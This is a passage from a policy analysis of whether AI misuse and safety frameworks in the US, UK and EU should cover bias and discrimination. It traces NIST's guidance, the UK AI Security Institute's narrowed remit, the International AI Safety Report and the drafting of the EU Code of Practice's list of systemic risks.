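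In the same month, Trump gave a reason specific to AI. In an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), he objected that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a different impact on protected groups. In the loan example, this could happen if the law required equal approval rates, because the lender would have to treat some people who will not repay as though they would. Requiring equal error rates would not force a perfectly accurate model to produce false results. The objection is therefore sound against one definition of fairness, but not against every attempt to prevent discrimination.

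### Whether bias would be safer inside the misuse guideline

These events suggest an argument for including bias in misuse-risk frameworks. The Blueprint is no longer on the White House website, NIST is rewriting the framework, and agencies have orders not to pursue disparate-impact cases, while the government's work on weapons and cyberattacks continues. A drafter might conclude that stand-alone guidance on bias is easy to withdraw, so it belongs in the document governments most want to keep. CDT's compromise of March 2025 now looks riskier than it did then.

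Guidance on bias would not have been safe in the misuse guideline either. If NIST had covered bias only there, its advice would now exist only in an unfinished draft, whereas the framework and the Profile are still on its website. The government kept a group of staff and a testing programme, but the Secretary of Commerce sets their remit and could easily have removed bias from it.

NIST dropped the word "bias" from the scope section of its misuse guideline in the second draft, which still cites Executive Order 14110 as part of its authority and so predates the order's revocation. The Trump administration therefore cannot have ordered the change, though NIST may have been anticipating the new administration.

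The framework has lasted better than the Blueprint, probably in part because Congress required it. The White House can tell NIST to rewrite the passages on bias, but only Congress can remove NIST's duty to define bias. On this evidence, advocates of bias guidance have more to gain from putting it into statute than from adding it to a guideline on weapons.

### Whether bias would endanger the rest

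The opposite lesson is that bias is so contested in American politics that including it could undermine the weapons and cyber guidance too. A government that dislikes one chapter may withdraw the whole document, or developers may stop trusting guidance that changes with each election. On this view, NIST was prudent to keep the misuse guideline narrow.

A dispute over a few references has left the whole AI Risk Management Framework under revision since July 2025, including its uncontroversial advice on security and reliability. Companies deciding whether to build their procedures around the framework have had to plan without knowing how much it will change. The same could happen to a guideline that covers both bias and misuse, and delay would do more harm there because the models improve so quickly.

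The White House asked NIST to delete references from the framework, not to scrap it. The Profile has listed bias and CBRN risks together since July 2024, and NIST still lists the Profile nearly two years later, with both risks included. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the fear that including bias would endanger the CBRN material, and so far the combined document has outlasted the narrow one. The test is weak because the Profile is voluntary and sets no limits that would burden a company, whereas binding rules would attract more opposition.

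Supporters of a narrow scope can point to the institute instead. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie attributed the survival of the institute's core mission to support from both parties, industry and the public. A security-only agenda probably helped keep that coalition together, but MacKenzie's account does not show that adding bias would have broken it. A narrow agenda also did not spare the institute from suspicion. When he announced the change, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

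The political risk also depends on which kind of discrimination a drafter wants to include. The administration objects to disparate-impact liability and to developers adjusting a model's outputs for the sake of representation, both of which concern unintended bias and its remedies. Direct discrimination by race or sex remains unlawful, and the administration says it wants the law against it enforced. A threat profile for an employer who tells a model to reject applicants of one race should therefore carry far less political risk than a rule about unequal outcomes.

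Officials would still disagree about examples of discriminatory misuse. Some would think first of an employer who screens out Black applicants, and others of an employer who tells the model to prefer minority applicants to meet a diversity target. Federal employment law protects people of every race, so NIST could write the profile to cover both employers without naming a group.

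## The UK AI Security Institute drops bias from its remit

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the US government renamed its own. Unlike NIST's misuse guideline, which never covered bias, the British institute's work included it at first, and the institute had tested models for bias before the government removed the subject from its remit.

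### The remit of 2023

At the institute's launch, the UK government promised that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of human control over AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists four "evaluation priorities": abilities that would help malicious users, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Societal impacts include "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination".

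The AI Safety Institute (2024) described two early studies of bias. In one, it repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in image models and found that newer models produced better pictures but kept the stereotypes. In the other, it invented profiles of teenagers, varied their sex or their parents' jobs, and had a language model act as a friend and recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers chose careers because a difference in future earnings is a concrete, measurable harm.

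The institute prepared this work as a demonstration for the 2023 AI Safety Summit and cautioned that the demonstrations were not robust evaluations. The work's most striking result concerns class, which is not a protected characteristic in British equality law, so it is evidence of model bias more than of discrimination in the legal sense.

Bias never had the same standing as weapons, even in 2023. In a paper for the summit, the UK government left bias and discrimination to existing processes and limited the meeting to misuse and loss of control. Three months later, the institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), listed societal impacts among four areas of testing in *Third progress report* but did not mention bias. The institute meanwhile planned to follow its bias study with work on how models affect people's psychology and beliefs.

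### What the government changed in 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated this in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He said his department was dealing with those matters through initiatives such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported work on reducing bias, and through its work on AI assurance (checks that AI systems are safe and trustworthy).

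The institute kept chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and "crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse" in its remit, and gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Kyle also wanted it to study dangers that come from the models themselves. Fraud against one person is not a catastrophe, so he was evidently singling out harms that involve crime or national security, rather than the most extreme harms.

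Only some forms of discrimination are crimes in Britain. Stirring up racial hatred is one, but an employer or landlord who turns people away because of their race usually commits a civil wrong, for which the victim has to sue. The criminal misuse team could therefore study the use of models to mass-produce racist incitement, though Kyle didn't mention this. A letting agent who used a model to keep out people of one national origin would fall outside the remit, even if the scheme was deliberate and the model helped a great deal. Parliament decided which wrongs are crimes long before foundation models existed, so the distinction is a poor guide to marginal risk.

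Officials said that little had changed. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change" and, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards*, a DSIT spokesperson went further and claimed that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". DSIT's own list of evaluation priorities shows that this is false. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, adds that the institute had invited grant applications on societal risks, including bias. Bias was a declared priority, though the institute had published little on it.

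The claim also weakens the case for the change, because if the institute had done little work on bias, dropping the subject freed few people to work on weapons.

### The reasons and the objections

Kyle's main reason was that the government was concentrating on "where the technology presents the most serious risks", as he told Axios (2025). He did not say that the institute was short of experts, but a year earlier, when it had 23 technical researchers, the institute said that it could not test every released model and had started with serious, plausible risks that it or its partners had the skills to assess.

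DSIT's founding paper offers a better argument for narrowing the remit. It points out that only governments can run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A university can find out what career advice a chatbot gives to poor teenagers, but it can't check a model's answers against classified material on nerve agents. If public money for testing is limited, it makes sense to spend it on tests that only governments can run.

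However, unlike most universities, the institute had access to models before their release. Nine leading companies had agreed at the 2023 summit to let governments test new models at that stage, when a developer can still correct a bias before anyone loses a job because of it. Tests with matched profiles also require fairly few resources, so adding some to the institute's existing checks would probably have taken little from its work on weapons.

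Kyle's other reason was that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but he gave no evidence for this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, called the narrowing "out of step with what the public wants and expects" in a statement that Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He gave no figures either. Birtwistle accepted that fast action on criminal misuse was laudable, but complained that the government had promised to tackle bias through the institute and that it was unclear whether any plan remained to tackle it elsewhere.

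Birtwistle also cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The best-known Australian and Dutch scandals involved automated benefit systems that predate today's foundation models. An institute that tests frontier models would not have caught the problems in those systems, so the scandals are better evidence for regulating the agencies that use them than for keeping bias in the institute's remit.

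Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, objected on different grounds. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, called the change a "downgrade of ethical considerations" and said that security and transparency reinforce each other. He worried that if the government took no interest in training data, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet companies. DSIT had suggested in 2023 that the institute might develop ways to examine training data for bias. The same techniques could also serve security by helping to find data that an attacker has poisoned.

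Meyer saw the change as part of a British strategy to align with the Trump administration. Both countries had refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration that same week. The timing is only circumstantial evidence for Meyer's interpretation, but Kyle's written statement to Parliament lends it some support. Kyle said the institute's work does not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which sounds as if he wanted to keep its scientists out of a political argument.

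### Where bias went

Neither of the programmes Kyle named replaced the institute's tests. In a later written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government referred to the Fairness Innovation Challenge in the past tense. It had run the challenge with Innovate UK, a public funding agency, and with the regulators for equality and for data protection. The challenge supported new ways of dealing with bias and helped the two regulators shape their guidance. That work is useful but different from testing the largest developers' new models. AI assurance, the other programme, is a continuing policy that covers far more than bias, and Kyle mentioned no bias tests that it would involve.

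The government mostly relies on the law that applies where people use AI. In October 2025, Lloyd (2025), a government spokesperson in the House of Lords, said in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", under rules that include equality legislation. DSIT wrote in evidence quoted at a UK parliamentary hearing that "organisations deploying AI remain accountable for discriminatory outputs".

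This approach works when one organisation's decisions reveal the problem, but less well when thousands of organisations share a slightly biased model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the largest gap among the newer models was about three percentage points. For a firm with 20 applicants, that is less than one person, and no audit of the firm's own records would detect it. Across 5,000 such firms, it could affect up to 3,000 people, depending on how many applicants belong to the disfavoured group. Testing the model itself could reveal the gap in an afternoon.

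The institute no longer appears to do such tests. Lloyd described its subjects as cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, and the institute seems to have published nothing like the career study since the change. Even if bias had stayed in the remit, the institute could only have reported its findings, because it is not a regulator and does not decide on releases. The MP Anneliese Dodds pointed to this weakness in a May 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief, saying that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than three million sexualised images.

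### Bias in the International AI Safety Report

Kyle and Birtwistle drew on the same scientific review. Kyle's letter cited its warning about dangers from the models themselves, while Birtwistle cited its finding that AI can amplify social and political biases and cause "concrete harm". Campaigners in the EU have also used the review to support wider rules.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has a full section on bias, which it classes as a malfunction alongside unreliability and loss of control. The evidence covers bias by race, sex, age, disability and political opinion, and includes findings that language models respond differently to African American English and Standard American English. Attempts to correct bias can also go wrong. For example, Google's Gemini depicted US senators from the 1800s as women of colour, possibly because its developers had tried to make its pictures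 more diverse.

The argument that bias is too hard to measure for a misuse framework also applies to dual-use risks, meaning risks from abilities that serve both good and harmful ends. According to the same section, nobody knows how to measure bias in general, or how to tell when a developer has reduced it enough, but "similar measurement gaps exist for dual-use risks". Poor measurement is therefore a reason for caution about limits of every kind, not just limits on bias.

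In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped bias along with privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Besides their reasons for concentrating on the frontier, they cited the declaration from the 2023 summit, which singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity as frontier risks but also recognised broader concerns such as fairness and human rights. Their wish to complement other bodies, chiefly a new United Nations scientific panel, can't fully explain the choice, because they kept a chapter on jobs, which the UN panel also covers. The difference in uncertainty explains more, since researchers know that models can be biased but can only guess how many jobs AI will replace.

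The UK institute provides the review's secretariat, and the review narrowed its scope in the year after the institute did. The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio attributed the change to extensive consultation, although the timing and the institute's role might suggest government influence. Governments had not all wanted the same thing, either. In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), Ireland's representative wrote that the lack of material on fundamental-rights assessments was "a significant omission".

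The UN panel has so far not filled the gap. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) gives the right to non-discrimination only two sentences in its overview of human rights, while the 2025 safety review has several pages on bias. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so he is well placed to divide the work between the two reviews. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

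### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

Critics could see the institute's new remit as confirming an older complaint that talk of AI catastrophes distracts from harms already happening. *Nature* made this complaint in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract people from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may have caused much of the talk about extinction. More investment also does not necessarily reduce attention to bias, because bias can embarrass the companies. The paper accepts, however, that technology executives may distract from present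 harms when they resist regulation and call for self-regulation instead.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with opening texts, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or to a control group that read none. Everyone then rated outcomes including immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

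Reading about extinction mostly did not make people less concerned about immediate harms, contrary to the complaint. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points. The main evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

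The results are good evidence against a large effect on individual readers, at least after one set of headlines. They are also relevant to Kyle's appeal to public expectations, because people in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But fraud and child abuse are also immediate harms, so the surveys don't show whether the public would prefer the institute to work on those or on bias.

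These experiments are even weaker evidence of how institutions divide their money and staff. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten, but an institute with one vacancy has to choose between a chemist and a social scientist. Officials may also respond to ministers, allies and companies more than to public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

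The British case gives mixed evidence on whether concern about extreme risks crowds out work on bias. That concern helped create the institute in 2023, and the institute then used part of its new capacity to study bias. Without that concern, the career study might never have existed. In 2025 the government removed bias from the institute's remit and added a team for ordinary crime, so if anything crowded bias out, it was a combination of crime, national security and politics, not fear of extinction alone. Kyle did not publish how many people had worked on bias or what they did afterwards, so nobody can say whether weapons research gained from the change.

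## The EU Code of Practice and its list of systemic risks

The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice had less freedom than NIST and the British government to decide whether their work on misuse would cover bias. The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The first two drafts required developers to assess large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The third draft removed that requirement, and the final text of July 2025 did not restore it.

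The Code's safety chapter is broader than NIST's misuse guideline because it also covers accidents and loss of control over AI. A harm can be in scope without a malicious user, so the dispute in Europe has not been about malicious intent.

### The legal definition

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
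2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, for instance from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk.

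Large-scale discrimination meets the second and third conditions fairly easily, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU and a biased model can pass its bias on to thousands of products. It is doubtful that discrimination meets the first condition, which requires a risk to be "specific" to what the most advanced models can do, because older and smaller models discriminate too.

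Recital 110 supports a broader view. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties themselves. In this one, the legislators noted that international approaches to AI had identified a need to pay attention to "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies".

### Discrimination in the four versions

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code, and one of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. The drafts show that discrimination was a compulsory item on the list of systemic risks until the third draft, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* reported. Some other secondary accounts date the change to the second draft.

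| Version | Compulsory risks | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Compulsory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Compulsory, except for intentional misuse |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | An example of other risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

All four versions also list bias as a possible source of systemic risk.

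The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies as a compulsory risk, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gives as examples the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products. It also says that the category "does not include the intentional misuse of models". The draft therefore covers unintended model bias but not an employer who tells a model to reject applicants of one race, which is the reverse of NIST's approach. The drafters gave no reason for the exclusion. They may have thought of discrimination as a tendency of the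 model, which a model that obeys a prejudiced employer need not have.

The second draft also came closer than any of the American or British documents to making bias a reason not to release a model. For every risk on the list, including discrimination, developers would have had to define a level that they considered unacceptable, at least without further safeguards. The experts left the choice of level to developers.

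The experts published their criteria for this list. They asked whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, whether major international frameworks recognised it, whether model developers could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. In December 2024 they evidently thought discrimination met these criteria well enough to be included. The legal definition did not change over the next three months, so the experts must have changed their minds about how to apply it.

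The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risks" that also included child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, neither of which had ever been compulsory to assess. Developers had to assess a risk on this list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The draft also required developers to define unacceptable levels of risk only for the four risks that remained compulsory.

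### What the final text requires

The four specified systemic risks in the final text, which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, are CBRN weapons and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each of them, a signatory has to do the following:

1. Write scenarios in which the harm could occur.
2. Collect outside information, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.
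3. Define measurable tiers of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
4. Decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model and adding safeguards, and then assess the risk again.
5. Justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and monitor the model after release.

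Discrimination gets this treatment only if signatories first identify it as a systemic risk. They must start by compiling a list of risks that could be systemic, drawing on examples in Appendix 1.1 that include "non-discrimination". They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk. Appendix 1.3.2 lists "discriminatory bias" among the sources, as a tendency a model may have. Finally, they decide whether each risk is systemic, which requires it to meet all three conditions from Article 3(65).

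The Code also lists characteristics that count towards a finding of systemic risk but cannot replace those conditions. For example, a risk may grow with the model's reach, set off other harms, or be difficult to reverse. Reach is the characteristic that best fits a slightly biased model with millions of users, and it was not on the equivalent list in the third draft.

Suppose a company expects employers all over the EU to use its new model. It tests the model on matched job applications and finds that the callback rate for applicants from one ethnic group is three percentage points lower. The company has to put discrimination on its list, and it can hardly deny that the effects would be large and would spread. But if it tests its previous model and finds the same gap, it can argue that the risk is not specific to the new model's advanced capabilities. If that is right, it has no further duty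 under the chapter to deal with the gap. If the tests were about nerve agents instead, the company would need an acceptable result before release even if the new model were no more capable in chemistry than the old one, although it could reuse parts of its earlier assessment.

If the company finds that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must follow nearly all the steps for a specified risk. The main difference is that it may replace the tiers with other criteria. That flexibility makes sense for bias, because the tiers must be based on capabilities and a biased model is not necessarily more capable. A limit on the gap in callbacks would be more useful than a capability tier.

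The compulsory list covers one form of deliberate discriminatory misuse under harmful manipulation. The definition of that risk mentions "exploitation based on protected characteristics", so it could cover a campaign that uses a model to talk members of a minority out of voting. It would not cover an employer or landlord who uses a model to turn people away, since they are not trying to manipulate anyone.

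The final text is somewhat stricter than the third draft, in which signatories were to consider the other risks "as appropriate". Signatories must now look for further risks, though they may decide not to include discrimination. The protests after the third draft may have contributed to this change.

### The drafters' reasons

In their notes on the third draft, the experts said they had shortened the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and because they had concluded that some other risks, though serious, were "better addressed" by other rules. They named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

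In a July 2025 statement, the chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter returned to the first reason, calling specificity the core of the definition. They said they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. Because hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This design is coherent, because the duties are demanding and make most sense for dangers that only a few companies' models pose.

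According to campaigners who quote the drafters' explainer, a third reason was that the experts wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a framework that many companies already used. This could well have persuaded more companies to sign. But it is a circular argument for leaving out discrimination, because most companies had left it out of their frameworks before anyone required them to include it.

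### The negotiators and the campaigners

In March 2025, eight politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on it, and Carme Artigas, who represented the national governments during Spain's presidency of the EU Council. The others came from several party groups, including the centre-right. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary, which they said had never been the intention, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

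Their main argument was that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks the developers of those models must assess. In the negotiators' view, advanced capabilities matter mainly for deciding which models are covered. Once a model is covered, its developer has to deal with any systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights.

This reading would make the Act simpler and fits Recital 110 well. But the legislators put the word "specific" into the definition of the risk itself, and the negotiators do not explain its purpose in their letter. A court would give more weight to the published text than to what negotiators later said they had meant. The negotiators also overstated their case by calling the assessments entirely voluntary. The third draft required them when a risk was foreseeable and specific, though in practice each developer would decide whether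 its own model met those conditions.

The 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others supported the negotiators in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They said independent assessors would examine only the risks a developer had selected, so they would not notice if it had wrongly left one out. Companies building products on the model could also find it harder to get information about an unselected risk. Under the final text, both objections also apply to risks that a developer considers and rejects.

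The campaigners also replied to the argument that discrimination arises in finished products and not in models. They pointed out that it can depend on how developers train and adjust a model, and that the Act gives developers duties even where companies further down the chain have duties too. The matched job applications support the first point because they can reveal a gap in the model before anyone builds a product on it. The amount of harm the gap causes still depends on the product. For example, an employer who uses the model only to schedule interviews will not reject anyone because of the gap.

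Finally, the campaigners accused the drafters of departing from an international consensus, citing the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. That argument is weaker now that the 2026 edition has dropped bias.

### Whether other EU laws fill the gap

In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT examined the drafters' second reason law by law and found that none of the four laws would reliably deal with a biased model.

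| Law | What it covers | The gap, according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules on high-risk systems | Systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring | They bind the companies that make or use the system, who may not control the model inside it |
| GDPR | Personal data | Whether it applies to a model depends on the individual case |
| Digital Services Act | Its risk assessments cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | It reaches a model's developer only if the developer also runs such a service |
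| Digital Markets Act | Large digital companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" | It contains no duties on fundamental rights |

The high-risk rules are the most relevant to discrimination, so CDT's criticism of them matters most. Suppose a small firm uses another company's model to build a tool that ranks CVs. The firm must manage risks to fundamental rights only if it can reasonably reduce them through the tool's design or by providing technical information. CDT argues that a bias in the underlying model would fall outside this duty, because redesigning the tool would not change the model. The Act also requires checks of training data for bias, but CDT thinks this helps only if the same company provides both the model and the tool. Public authorities, but only some private companies, must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it.

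CDT overstates this a little, because the small firm can remove names from the CVs, test the rankings, or switch to a different model. But it can't retrain the model, and under the third draft the developer did not have to tell the firm what it had done to detect bias in the training data. The draft therefore left the problem to companies with less information and control than the developer.

Two of the other laws do little to support the drafters' argument. CDT discusses the GDPR mainly as a privacy law, and the drafters did not explain how it would stop a model from ranking one group below another. The Digital Markets Act concerns competition, so it is unclear why they mentioned it in connection with fundamental rights.

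The Digital Services Act is more useful because it explicitly requires the largest platforms to assess risks to non-discrimination. However, CDT cites an early analysis that found the platforms' first reports focused on what users post and neglected the platforms' own design and algorithms. The law also usually would not cover a model that employers use through a private connection.

Neither the drafters' note nor CDT's brief mentions the EU's equality directives, which forbid employers to discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics, whatever tools they use. The directives support the drafters' case better than the Digital Markets Act does. But they have the same problem as Britain's reliance on equality law, because a small gap between groups may not show up in one employer's records.

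CDT also found two provisions of the AI Act hard to reconcile with the drafters' narrow reading. Developers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer may therefore have to report mass discrimination that it had no duty to look for beforehand. The Commission can also write its own rules to replace technical standards that do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, and CDT found it odd that a code with the same fault would be acceptable.

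Incident reports could bring discrimination back into the assessment. The final text requires signatories to consider serious incidents and near misses when they list possible risks. After a major scandal, a developer would find it harder to dismiss discrimination as a risk, though it could still argue that an older model would have done the same.

### Weak evidence for the compulsory risks

Some critics objected more to the risks on the list than to the absence of discrimination. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, commented on the first draft in *EU AI Act*. It warned that the effort spent on the chosen categories would probably leave risks with better recent evidence "under-resourced". Discrimination was still on the compulsory list at that stage. CDT (2024) also thought the first list focused too much on severe risks whose likelihood, or even definition, was unclear, and expected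 developers to prioritize whatever the Code highlighted.

Hugging Face repeated its objection after the third draft, which required developers to assess loss of control but not discrimination. It added that smaller developers of open models could not show that they had taken due care over risks nobody knew how to assess. This is a serious difficulty for a rule that requires measurable tiers, because a small company can test for discrimination with matched job applications but would struggle to show that its model could never escape human control.

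The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the drafters wanted stricter measures for severe harms even when the probability was uncertain. They also cited the precautionary principle, which in EU law allows officials to act before the science is complete. On this view, weak evidence about a possible catastrophe is a reason to investigate it, and smaller, well-documented harms can be left to ordinary law.

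The evidence for some of the compulsory risks has also improved since Hugging Face wrote, notably through developers' own tests for biological weapons later in 2025. The objection now gives less reason to take anything off the list, but still some reason to add discrimination, because the drafters can't claim to have kept only the risks that developers know how to measure.

Hugging Face wanted more risks on the list, but it also worried that developers would handle the better-documented risks badly if they looked only at the model and ignored how people use it. A compulsory bias test could lead to this if a developer tested its model on invented CVs, passed, and then ignored how employers used the model.

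### Three readings of "specific"

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes three possible meanings of the disputed word "systemic".

The word could refer to a category of risk, such as cyberattacks or discrimination. A category would then count only if it was absent from less advanced models. That would leave almost nothing on the list, because it would exclude not only discrimination but also cyberattacks and biological terrorism, which older models can give some help with.

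It could instead refer to the level of risk. If the most advanced models help attackers far more than older ones do, the risk counts as specific to the advanced models, even if older models may help a little. This resembles marginal risk, except that the comparison is with less advanced models, not all existing tools. A high risk does not qualify if it is just as high in older models.

On the loosest reading, a risk need only come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. Writing text is one such capability, so discrimination by a text model could easily qualify.

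Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. This reading fits the Act's definition of risk and the statement in Recital 110 that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. The loosest reading conflicts with the AI Office's guidelines, which treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most advanced models. The computing threshold would also make little sense under the loosest reading, because much smaller models can write text.

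Hacker and colleagues then apply this test to large-scale discrimination. They acknowledge that the evidence on whether bias grows as models advance is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in certain model families. CDT was more confident that bias grows, based on a study in which larger models were more prejudiced against African American English. Hacker and colleagues argue mainly that people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so the same bias does more harm. They conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk.

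The answer therefore depends on what a developer measures. If an older model lowers one ethnic group's callback rate by three percentage points, and employers use it on a million applications from that group, the group loses 30,000 callbacks. If a newer, less biased model lowers the rate by two points, but employers use it on five million such applications, the group loses 100,000 callbacks, more than three times as many.

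Counting the harm in this way seems right if the aim is to protect people, but it is a strained reading of the Act. Article 3(65) treats reach as one reason a risk has a significant impact, and separately requires the risk to be specific to capabilities. If popularity alone made a risk specific, the requirement would exclude very little. Hacker and colleagues also apply the argument inconsistently. They are much more doubtful that false statements by AI models qualify as a systemic risk, because these become rarer as models advance, yet the most popular models also spread their false statements to the most people.

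The argument is stronger when the model's reach results from its capabilities. If employers let a new model reject applicants because it is the first one good enough to read a whole application, its capabilities have caused additional discrimination. If they switched from an older model with the same gap, or from equally prejudiced recruiters, little has changed. A developer would need to know what its customers did before, and the Code's methods for gathering outside information, such as market analyses and interviews, could help it find out.

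The condition about the EU market is less of an obstacle. Hacker and colleagues argue that biased hiring and credit scoring distort markets by keeping people out of jobs they are suited to and restricting access to capital. They would still delete this condition from the Act, because discrimination violates people's dignity whether or not it has economic effects.

Their main proposal is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which companies to regulate. The EU could still limit the heaviest duties to large developers, but it would no longer have to claim that only the most advanced models pose such risks. This would also solve what they call the "moving target problem". At present, a model can stop counting as one of the most advanced when better ones appear, even if millions of people still use it and its biases have not changed.

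### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

By the end of July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had committed to signing the Code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta still has to comply with the Act, which does not depend on the Code's list.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. A signatory that never considered discrimination would be in breach of the Code, but one that considered it and decided it was not specific might have complied. The AI Office receives the full reports, but outsiders would find it difficult to tell the two cases apart, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

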